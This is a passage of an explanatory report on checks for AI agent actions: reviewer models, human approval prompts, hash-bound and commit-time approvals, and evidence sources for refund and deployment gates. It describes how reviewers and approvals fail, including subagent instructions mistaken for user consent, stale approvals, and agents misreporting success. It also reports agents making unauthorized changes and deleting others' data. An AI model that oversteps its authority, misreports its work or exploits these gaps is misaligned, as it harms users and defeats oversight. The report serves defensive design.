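| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

When the reviewer read more dialogue, it prevented more harm but also blocked more harmless work. Giving it a prediction of a command's effects had the same drawback. It could tell the twins apart only when it saw the observed effects. Wu and colleagues ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, recorded what changed, and undid the changes if the reviewer refused the command.

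The last two rows offer some support for Anthropic's view that extra text can hurt, since the reviewer did better without the dialogue once it had the effects. But the difference is only about seven tasks, and destroying the file was always wrong in this test. If a user might want a file deleted, the reviewer has to read the request.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with the built-in review, and in 6.9% with their own review and the same two models. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the harm was less often hidden inside a tool, the rate fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. Because of the substitute models, these figures are a poor estimate of how auto mode performs with Claude, but they show how much better evidence can help the same reviewer. The method is limited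 because undoing a trial run restores local files but can't recall a message or payment already sent.

### When one agent instructs another

Coding agents increasingly delegate tasks to helper agents, called subagents. This creates a problem for any reviewer that relies on the user's messages. Suppose a user asks why the nightly build is slow. The main agent decides that old files are to blame and tells a subagent to delete a particular folder on a shared server. In the subagent's session, that instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. It names the action and the exact target, so a reviewer that saw only that session would find an unusually clear authorization, even though the user only asked a question and never authorized a deletion.

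In a subagent's session, the main agent's messages look like the user's, so a reviewer can still treat the main agent's claims as user approval even if the agent's prose is removed before review. The same failure occurs when a support worker types "approved by manager" because the agent said so, except that in a subagent's session the software makes the claim look like the user's without anyone repeating it.

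Anthropic therefore has the task reviewed before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote. It also suspends any rule that would let the main agent start subagents without review. The subagent's actions then go through the same checks as the main agent's, and the current version of Claude Code ignores any looser permission setting in the subagent's configuration. Claude Code has since begun to review messages that agents send each other while they work, although Anthropic allows ordinary messages within one group of cooperating agents by default.

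The reviewer also checks a subagent's work and final report when it finishes, before the main agent reads the report. The subagent may have read a hostile web page during its task, or may report success after failing. If something looks wrong, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. If the reviewer is unavailable, the main agent gets a note to verify the work.

A warning is weaker than a refusal because it works only if the main agent acts on it. In Hu's experiment, warnings lost much of their effect after another model summarized them. The reviewer will still check the main agent's next command, but an unsupported claim in the report can reach the user without another command for the reviewer to check.

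In Codex, the review of delegated work also depends on the sandbox, because the reviewer reads only attempts to leave it. On 18 November 2026, Releasebot listed a fix for a bug that could make child threads (sessions started from within another session) lose their sandbox restrictions. A subagent without those restrictions would have needed to ask for approval less often, so the reviewer would have read fewer of its actions.

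## When is a person's approval an independent check?

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. This seems a reasonable fallback because the user can give permission herself, while a reviewer model can only look for it in her messages. But her approval adds little if she didn't read the request or read only the agent's description of it. Even a careful approval can be applied to a different action or remain in force after she changes her mind.

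### How often people stop a dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to plant a command that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The reviewer model behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

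Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts follow from the totals:

| | Reviewer model blocked | Reviewer model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the model for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because the missed commands were harder for anyone to recognize.

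People also stopped fewer of the planted commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop may be due to habit, or the people who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. These are good reasons to doubt the exact 13.6% figure, but a developer protecting her own database would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the model.

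Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

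Many users turn off the prompts that interrupt them. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all prompts.

### Asking less often

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up much less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants done, which she knows better than anyone. Still, many of these rejections may be requests for a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger in a plan.

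Approving a plan also leaves many details undecided. If the plan includes "remove the unused files", the agent still has to work out which files are unused, and the user hasn't seen the list. Her approval is good evidence that she wants a cleanup, but not that she wants a particular folder deleted.

Another way to save people's attention is to ask them only about actions that could do lasting damage. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents, built by researchers at Amazon, that works this way. The agent can act without asking if the software can undo the action, or if a person has limited its reach in advance, for example by listing the websites it may contact. By default, anything else goes to a reviewer model, which may propose a safer way to do the same work. If the reviewer objects, the agent can give up the action or defend it, and the system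 asks a person only if the two still disagree after another round. In unattended sessions, the system refuses the action by default if they still disagree.

This keeps the number of questions low, but a person never sees a risky action that both models accept. The reviewer also reads the agent's stated reason, as Codex's reviewer does. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that this reason can omit where a value came from. They rely mainly on fixed limits on what each agent can reach and use the review as an extra layer.

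Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given Anthropic's own study, this advice makes most sense if approval requests for such changes are rare enough for someone to read each one properly.

### What the approver sees

Suppose an agent asks a manager, "Pay Hartley Ltd its usual monthly invoice?" The agent has copied the wrong account number, so the payment would go to another company. The manager knows Hartley, expects the invoice and approves. She has checked the agent's description carefully, but the payment system will use the account number, which she never saw. She therefore had no chance to catch the error, unlike Citibank's three approvers, who had the correct account fields on their screen but misunderstood them.

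Software outside the agent should therefore write the approval screen from the call. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested replacing approval cards written by the agent with cards that software wrote from the actual call. Language models acting as approvers caught far more bad actions with the software-written cards, but no human approvers took part.

Copying the raw call onto the screen isn't always enough, because few managers would notice one wrong digit in an account number. The software can look up the account in the company's supplier register and display the name it finds there. If the name isn't Hartley, the manager has a reason to stop. The screen can still include the agent's explanation if it is clearly labeled as the agent's.

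### The amount and the payee

European banks face a similar problem when customers pay online. A customer might approve a €200 payment to a furniture shop, and faulty or hostile software might then use that approval to send €2,000 somewhere else. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this with a rule called dynamic linking.

The rule builds on strong customer authentication, in which the customer proves her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code. Under dynamic linking, the bank must tell her the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code is invalid. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once, so the shop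 can't use the same code to take €200 twice.

The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering. Otherwise, hostile software could display the €200 payment while the bank generated a valid code for the €2,000 one, which the customer never agreed to.

The rule for batches is looser: the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. Suppose a company approves €9,000 for one supplier and €1,000 for another. Swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees, so a code that met only this requirement would remain valid. A gate that requires a person's approval for a group of actions should bind that approval to every item in the group.

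The regulation also reduces how often customers must authenticate. A bank may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. It may also skip strong authentication for payees on a customer's list of trusted recipients, but the customer must authenticate to create or change that list. Both exemptions have a limit that the payee can't remove. A Claude Code rule that allows any Python program has no comparable limit on the damage those programs can do.

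An approval also has to reach the gate by a route the agent can't use. Article 9 requires that a breach of one authentication element not compromise the others, and calls for extra protection when one device serves several purposes. An agent that operates the user's computer might be able to click an "approve" button on the same screen, and the gate would record the click as a human approval. A confirmation on the user's phone avoids this if the agent has no access to the phone.

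The Council's October 2026 text of the EU's revised payment rules isn't yet law. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that under this text, a purchase an AI agent makes at the customer's request wouldn't count as a merchant-initiated payment, so it couldn't skip strong authentication on that basis.

### Binding an approval to one action

Most agent actions have more details than an amount and a payee. A gate can bind an approval to all of them with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a standard method such as SHA-256, it isn't practical to find a different text with that hash.

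Suppose the agent proposes this payment:

```
action:   pay_supplier
account:  70318825
amount:   15000.00 USD
invoice:  2201
```

The approval then works like this:

1. The gate writes the call in a fixed format, with the fields always in the same order. Otherwise "15000" and "15000.00" would produce different hashes for the same payment.
2. It builds the manager's screen from this text and adds the supplier's name from the register.
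3. It computes the hash of the text. Here the hash begins with 7c1e (an invented value).
4. When the manager approves, the gate stores the hash with her name and an expiry time.
5. Just before paying, the payment system computes the hash of the call it is about to carry out. It pays only if the hash matches an approval that is unexpired and unused, and it marks the approval as used in the same step.

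In symbols, a call *c* may run only if H(*c*) = *h*, where *h* is the approved hash. The gate would treat later requests as follows:

| Request after the approval | Its hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same payment | 7c1e… | Runs |
| The same payment a second time | 7c1e… | Refused, because the approval is used up |
| $150,000 to the same account | b09d… | Refused |
| $15,000 to another account | 41fa… | Refused |

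The payment system must compute the hash itself. If it accepted a hash from the agent, the agent could attach the approved hash, 7c1e, to any payment, and the hash would be another self-report. When one program handles both the approval and the payment, it can save the approved call and run the saved copy. A hash is more useful when approval and payment happen in different systems, or when the manager's phone has to sign what she approved.

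A matching hash doesn't show that the manager read the screen. Hashing also detects changes only to the text that was hashed. If she approves the command `sh ./cleanup.sh`, the hash covers the script's name but not its contents, so the agent can rewrite the script afterwards without changing the hash.

Real products have had this problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the reported flaws. In five cases, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on changed, such as the contents of a script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product ran. For example, one approval screen left out some of a command's arguments, and in another case a command approved for one folder ran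 in a different one. Because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, the collection shows how approvals can fail but not how often they do.

L3M includes the contents in the hash. Its example is a Makefile, the build file that determines what `make clean` deletes. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can "bless" it for use. The system then hashes the file together with the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the result where no agent session can write. If the agent changes any of these files, the hashes no longer match, and the system refuses to run the Makefile until a person blesses it again. The agent also can't add arguments to the run.

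The blessing still doesn't cover everything that could affect the result. For example, a script might read a list of folders to delete from a data file that isn't part of the hash. Strict binding also means that even correcting a typo in a comment makes the blessing lapse. If this happens twenty times a day, people may start blessing files without reading them. L3M reduces the need for blessings by offering a restricted kind of Makefile for which the system writes every command and keeps all output in one folder. Because the system can undo these runs, they don't need a person's approval.

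### Approvals that no longer hold

Software can still match the approved hash after a person withdraws their approval. Suppose a manager approves the release of a new software version at 10:00 and withdraws her approval at 10:05, after a customer reports a bug. At 10:20 the agent finishes its tests and publishes the version she had approved. Checking the hash wouldn't have prevented the release, because the software was the same as when she approved it.

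Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the moment the action takes effect, which he calls commit-time authorization. The approval must still be in force and cover this exact action. Any facts it depends on must still be true, any earlier steps it requires must be complete, and the task must not have been cancelled. If one approval has lapsed but another valid one covers the same action, the action can go ahead.

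A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a customer ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8, and a manager gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. If a gate checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current version, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, even though nobody currently approves the change to version 8.

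If a gate confirms the approval and runs the action two seconds later, the manager may withdraw the approval in between. The system that makes the change therefore has to check the approval and apply the change as one indivisible step.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice a lost approval themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During a task, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. With no gate to stop them, the agents made these unauthorized changes:

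| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's servers refused some of the requests.)

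The results in the first column are partly unavoidable, since many of the changes were invisible to an agent that received no signal. The results with the status tool are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and made almost no unauthorized changes, while Sonnet checked it in only 12. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but they have to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

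In a second experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs in a software library and published the result. After the agent had read the approval for publishing to the live system, the owner withdrew it without telling the agent. When the publishing service checked only that the code was consistent, the agent published to the live system without authority in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests each time. When the service also checked the approval, the agent published to the live system in none of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, it published instead to a staging system, for which it had separate approval. The instructions had named that alternative, so this isn't evidence that agents would find one themselves.

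Sometimes the agent has no opportunity to notice that circumstances have changed since a person approved its action. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved call without checking whether anything has changed. In a test of this feature, all 28 proposed changes went through without valid authority, while a version with a check at the moment of execution blocked all 28. The model had no turn between the change in circumstances and the execution, so even a very careful agent couldn't have stopped them.

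The perfect scores for the checked versions were nearly guaranteed, as with Sankar and colleagues' gate, because the same rule decided what to block and what to count as a violation. The publishing service also allowed all 12 releases whose approval was still valid, which is more informative. In the LangChain tests, however, an approval lapsed when anyone edited any part of a ticket, even a field the agent hadn't read, which caused three or four refusals per model. A gate can avoid some of these refusals by tying the approval only to the facts that mattered to the decision.

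Checking at the last moment is harder when one system holds the approvals and another makes the changes. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact action. The permit remains valid until it expires even if the manager withdraws her approval, so with a ten-second permit the action can still go ahead up to about ten seconds after she withdraws it. A shorter permit reduces that delay but may expire before a busy system can use it. With sixteen programs working at once on separate records, about 95% of the actions finished in time with a 0.1-second permit, and all of them did with a one-second permit.

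## Which evidence should a gate use for each kind of claim?

A last-moment check can confirm that a manager's approval still holds, but not whether a database is live or a parcel has come back. The gate needs a source for each of those facts. The failures at banks and audited companies and the experiments on AI agents suggest five requirements for a source, which also apply to evidence of a person's approval.

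### What makes a source admissible

The agent must not be able to write, alter or select the evidence. Rusnak supplied the exchange rates that his bank used to value his positions, and Kerviel cancelled fake trades before anyone could confirm them. Wasendorf selected the evidence by choosing the address to which his auditor's request was sent.

The gate has to fetch the evidence itself, because an accurate record can become inaccurate before it reaches the gate. According to press reports, EY accepted screenshots from Wirecard and its trustee when it could have asked the bank. Records can also become inaccurate without any dishonesty, as in Hu's experiment, where summaries weakened the "unverified" warning.

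The keeper of the source must be in a position to know the fact. Wirecard's trustee was not, because only the bank could confirm what was in the account. The right keeper also depends on whether the claim is about authority or a fact.

The evidence must apply to the specific action and still be valid when the agent takes it. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, agents published software based on an approval that the owner had since withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical support agent that keeps relying on stored permission decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The attacker gains access to customer accounts and then to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

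If the evidence is missing, the gate must refuse the action or pass it to someone who can check the claim. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged actions without seeing the user's request, it allowed nearly all of them. The gate should also record why the evidence is missing. For example, a return is unproven whether the warehouse system is offline or shows no arrival. If the system is offline, the agent should try again later, but if it shows no arrival, the customer has to wait for her parcel to reach the warehouse.

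### Seven common claims

| Claim | Inadequate evidence | Adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The user approved this" | The agent's statement, or a colleague's note that repeats it | The user's own confirmation of this exact action, still in force, which reaches the gate by a route the agent can't use |
| "This resource is mine" or "this is only a test copy" | Its name, or a label the agent can edit | The platform's record of who created it, or the operations team's list of live systems, matched to the address the command will reach |
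| "The tests passed" | A pasted log, or tests the agent wrote or changed | The gate's own run of a protected set of tests on the exact version awaiting release |
| "A backup exists" | A success message from the backup command | The backup service's record of a recent copy that this action can't delete, and of a successful trial restore |
| "The customer is verified" | A field the agent fills in | The identity system's record for this session and this account |
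| "This is low risk" | The agent's rating | A category the company assigned in advance, plus the amount, the target and the observed effects |
| "The task is finished" | The agent's final message | A comparison of the resulting records with what the user requested |

Names are weak evidence because an agent can easily confuse them, as with the job it was told to cancel on a computing cluster. Two databases may both be named "orders", so the gate has to look up the one at the address in the command.

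A backup must be stored where the action can't affect it. The PocketOS deletion erased the backups too, so a gate that only confirmed that backups existed would have allowed the deletion. A backup can also be too old or impossible to restore. Restoring a large database may take hours, so a company would probably run trial restores on a schedule and have the gate check the date of the last successful one.

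Whether an action is "low risk" is a judgment, so no database can confirm it. The gate has to check facts instead, such as how much money would move and whether anyone could get it back. Dykstra argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions count as reversible and which need review, because an agent shouldn't set its own limits while it works.

An agent's claim that a task is finished often authorizes the next step, even though it may look harmless because the work is already over. Suppose an agent reports that it has copied two million customer records to a new system and asks to delete the old one. The gate can count the records in both systems and compare their contents before it allows the deletion.

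### One false return, traced through both gates

A customer has bought headphones for $180 under order 1234. She tells the retailer's agent "I posted it yesterday", although she hasn't. The agent treats this as a completed return and requests the refund. The two refund gates would handle the request like this:

| Condition | Gate that reads the form | Gate that checks the records |
|---|---|---|
| At most $500 | $180, so it passes | $180, so it passes |
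| Verified customer | The agent wrote "true", so it passes | The identity system shows a verified login, so it passes |
| Customer owns the order | No check | The order database shows her account, so it passes |
| Order came back | The agent wrote "true", so it passes | The warehouse has no arrival record, so it fails |
| Result | The retailer pays $180 | The gate holds the refund |

The gate that reads the form also leaves a misleading log. A supervisor who reviews the refund later will see "order returned: true" and may have no reason to look further.

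After the record-checking gate holds the refund, the agent might add that the warehouse scanner is down. Under the one-way rule, this explanation can't count towards approval. The gate can safely show the agent what is missing, because the agent can't create an arrival record. If the scanner really is down, a warehouse worker can look for the parcel and enter the return by hand.

The agent could instead try the number of an order that did come back. If the order belongs to someone else, the ownership check stops it. But suppose the same customer once returned a $20 cable. Nothing in the gate compares the refund with the price of the order, or checks whether the retailer has already refunded it. The agent could therefore refund $500 for the cable, and then do it again. Every record would be genuine, and every condition in the retailer's policy would hold. The policy needs another condition:

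```
allow the refund if
    amount <= 500
    and amount <= price paid for this order minus earlier refunds
    and the identity system shows a verified customer in this session
    and the order database shows that this customer owns the order
    and the warehouse record shows that the order came back
otherwise
    hold the refund and report which condition failed
```

The gate must get the price and the earlier refunds from the payment system. That system must also check the remaining balance and make the payment in one indivisible step, or two requests that arrive together could both pass.

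A customer could still return an empty box, and the warehouse scan would be genuine. To catch this, the gate would need a record that somebody opened the parcel. The retailer has to decide whether an inspection is worth the cost for a pair of $180 headphones.

### Separate roles for an agent that runs commands

Refund policies are fairly easy to turn into database queries. An agent that runs arbitrary commands is harder to check, because it can write the same harmful action in many ways. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design that divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts the action, a gate applies fixed rules, an executor runs what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate, its rules and the log are stored where the agent can't change them. The agent can submit a structured request, such as "delete" and a full file path,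 so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. If the gate asks a person and nobody answers in time, it refuses the action.

Jing tried 117 dangerous commands that used various disguises, such as abbreviated folder names:

| Setup | Dangerous commands that got through |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules applied to the command text | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

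These figures are deliberately pessimistic. When the gate would have asked a person, Jing assumed that the agent would approve its own request and counted the command as a success for the attacker. Jing applied the same rule to three models instructed to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. By this count, they "permitted" 78% of the dangerous operations, but that figure includes cases in which the model correctly asked for approval, so it is a poor measure of how often the models would have gone ahead without asking.

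The sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, and the 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because those five were not the commands the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file on another drive without any error message.

The complete system also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11%). None of these refusals came from the gate's rules. Jing traces them to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed writing to a temporary folder, and the sandbox, which allowed writing only in the working folder. Aligning the two should let some of these tasks through.

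Testing also exposed a bug that made the gate reject every request of certain types. In the overall results this looked like strictness, so a company that counts only blocked attacks could mistake a broken gate for a good one. In another test, the log lost 10% to 31% of the records when several programs wrote to it at once, until Jing fixed it. A gate that checks such a log for an earlier approval might fail to find one that had been given.

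Jing's gate mostly examines the action itself. This works well against disguised commands, but it wouldn't show whether an order had been returned.

### A gate that requires documents

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gate that does ask for outside facts. Each rule lists the types of evidence an action needs. A software release might require an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the release. The gate checks each item's source, age and signature and looks for contradictions. It then decides as follows:

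```
deny     if any matching rule forbids the action
review   if any matching rule requires a person,
         or a required type of evidence is missing,
         or no rule matches
allow    otherwise
```

The evidence is complete only if the gate has accepted at least one item of every required type, so ten weak documents can't replace a missing change ticket. The gate sends some actions to a person even when the evidence is complete, because documents can show that someone prepared a release properly but not that anyone accepted responsibility for it.

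In 60,000 invented cases, the gate never allowed an action it should have stopped. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly approved actions in 28.7% of all cases. The correct answers came from rules much like the gate's own, so the perfect score was nearly guaranteed. The 28.7% mainly reflects how many of the invented cases depended on evidence.

A smaller test gives a better idea of how often the gate delays acceptable actions. Two people independently judged 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one. They would have allowed 80, reviewed 20 and denied 50. The gate allowed none of the 70 they would have reviewed or denied, though with so few cases the true rate of wrongful approvals could still be as high as about 4%. It sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions (37.5%) to review. The paper reports this as 20% because it divides by all 150 cases. The developers had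 themselves marked those 30 cases for review, so the delays came more from cautious rules than from missing documents.

An ordinary language model, Gemma 4 31B, did better on the same scenarios. It also made no wrongful approvals, and it sent only one acceptable action to review. But Gemma was given the facts of each case, with no agent misstating them, so the test shows only that a model can apply a policy sensibly to true facts.

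The design also has a gap if the agent chooses which documents to submit, because it can leave out one that contradicts the others. Suppose a signed report records that the tests passed and a later one records that they failed. Both are genuine, but an agent that submits only the first hides the contradiction. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue that removing evidence can't create a new approval, which is true of required documents but not of contradicting ones. The gate therefore has to collect the documents itself, along with fields such as the action's impact and the sensitivity of the data. One passage of their paper has the planner supply this context, which is a self-report, while another assigns it to separately authenticated sources.

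### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Several of its recommendations closely match the requirements for evidence. It recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. It also recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that monitoring systems compare agents' reports with system logs. In uncertain situations, agents should stop and refer the issue to a person.

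The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a person for high stakes. They don't say what evidence those agents should use, although agreement adds little if all of them read the description written by the agent proposing the action.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that in August 2026 an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by recommending that people review and approve agents' actions. That would help only if the approval screen showed whose entry the agent was about to remove. A gate could also have checked who owned the entry and refused the removal without asking anyone.

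Other government guidance also focuses on when to involve a person. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* tells government agencies to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology authority, starts with assessing the risks of an agent's actions. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), the framework also has organizations define significant checkpoints that require human approval.

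Among financial regulators, Singapore's has gone furthest. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), with banks and technology companies, published a framework called SAFR that puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the checkpoint verifies the agent's identity, compares the action with the institution's rules, and then denies, escalates, executes or merely observes the action. The framework also keeps a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. If the agent writes the whole record, the checkpoint relies on a self-report, so a bank that adopts SAFR needs to get the evidence from another source.

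Banks don't have to adopt SAFR, which is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). In November 2025, MAS proposed separate guidelines on AI risk, which Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes as proportionate controls that include human oversight.

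Jing cites a 2026 standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, that requires application logic or a policy engine, rather than the model, to make access decisions for agents. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which also covers systems without AI, includes separation of duties and the protection of audit records from unauthorized changes.

### When the agent produced the only evidence

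Often no outside record exists to check a claim against. Suppose an agent has read 2,000 scanned invoices, decided they are all duplicates, and asks to delete them. No database lists which invoices are duplicates, because finding them was the agent's job.

The gate can sometimes repeat the agent's work. If the agent added up a column of figures, ordinary code can add them again from the original file. A second model could also compare the invoices. It would provide new evidence because it would read the originals and not the first agent's report, but two similar models may misread the same blurred scan in the same way.

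A person could check a random sample instead. The gate has to choose the sample after the agent has submitted its final list, so that the agent can't take special care over those invoices. Suppose the person checks 100 of the 2,000 and finds no mistakes. If *k* invoices were really not duplicates, the chance of missing all of them would be roughly

(1 − 100/2,000)ᵏ = 0.95ᵏ.

For *k* = 58 this is about 5%, so the clean sample is good evidence that the agent made fewer than about 60 mistakes. That may be acceptable for archiving the files, but it is poor support for permanently deleting them.

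A third option is to allow only a version of the action that someone can undo. The agent could archive the invoices for 90 days or save an email as a draft. The limit has to be outside the agent's control, since an archive that the agent can empty offers little protection. Someone also has to check the results before the 90 days end, or the delay will achieve nothing.

In longer tasks, a gate can use the agent's earlier steps as part of the evidence. The system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts only tool calls that it allowed and that succeeded, so a plan the agent only described doesn't count. Results from lightly checked lookups can fill in a detail such as a file's identifier, but they can't introduce a new recipient or amount. If outside text first proposed an address as part of an action, the address doesn't gain authority by appearing again in later results. The main tests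 used two older, small models, so it is less certain how well this works with stronger agents.

### Where the checking stops

Every source has a maintainer who could be careless or dishonest. A retailer might check its warehouse workers' entries against camera footage, but then it has to trust whoever runs the cameras. The company must eventually accept some source without a further check, and it should record which one.

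Mohsenzadegan and colleagues assume that their gate, the policy store, the identity system, the cryptographic keys and the connections to evidence sources are all secure. Their tests don't show what happens if an attacker takes over one of these.

For the refund gate, the list would include the warehouse staff, the administrators of the order, identity and payment systems, and anyone who can change the gate's code. It would not include the agent or the customer. The company can reasonably stop at a keeper whom the agent can't influence and whose mistakes would be discovered in some other way. A warehouse worker might record a false return for a friend, but the next stock count should show that the headphones are missing.

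The boundary also has to exist in practice. While Jing ran a comparison with the sandbox turned off, two test commands reached the live installation through a network path and deleted a protected file. A similar problem arises if a company lets one agent both handle refunds and maintain the order database. The gate could still query the database, but the agent could edit the records it relies on.

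Dykstra proposes testing such assumptions by breaking them. An auditor might change an agent's permissions or cut off a data feed, then measure how long the system takes to detect that its earlier evidence no longer applies. For the refund gate, the auditor could disconnect the warehouse records and see whether refunds stop or continue on old data.

### How much checking an action deserves

Independent evidence takes time to fetch, and getting it from a person takes much longer than getting it from a database. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' gate needed about 10 milliseconds per request in one test, but a request that goes to review must wait until someone reads it.

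A rough calculation can show where a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions that the check catches, *L* the loss that nobody could undo, and *c* the cost of the check, including delays and blocked legitimate work. The check pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.5% and *d* is 90%. Checking a $20 refund then saves 9 cents on average, and checking a $500 refund saves $2.25. A one-cent automatic lookup is worthwhile for both refunds, but a $5 human review isn't worthwhile for either. Checking the deletion of a live database worth $2 million saves $9,000 on average, so even a slow and expensive review makes sense. A good backup lowers *L*, which is one reason to verify the backup before deciding how much else to check.

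The calculation treats each action separately, but an agent that misapplies a rule may repeat the mistake many times. A thousand unchecked $20 refunds could cost $20,000. The company therefore needs a limit on total refunds, like the one in the European rules for small payments, as well as a limit on each refund. It also needs independent evidence to estimate *p*, because the agent's own reports may omit its errors.

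The gate has to set the level of checking based on the action and on records, because an agent that rated its own risk could avoid review.

Waiting can also cause harm. An agent that defends a company's network may detect an attack at 3 a.m., when nobody is available to approve a response. Dykstra suggests allowing rapid, temporary containment but requiring an operator's approval before any lasting change. The gate might let the agent disconnect one computer for an hour, then reconnect it automatically unless an operator extends the block. An attacker could try to trigger false alarms that take healthy computers offline, so the gate would need to limit how many computers the agent can disconnect at once.
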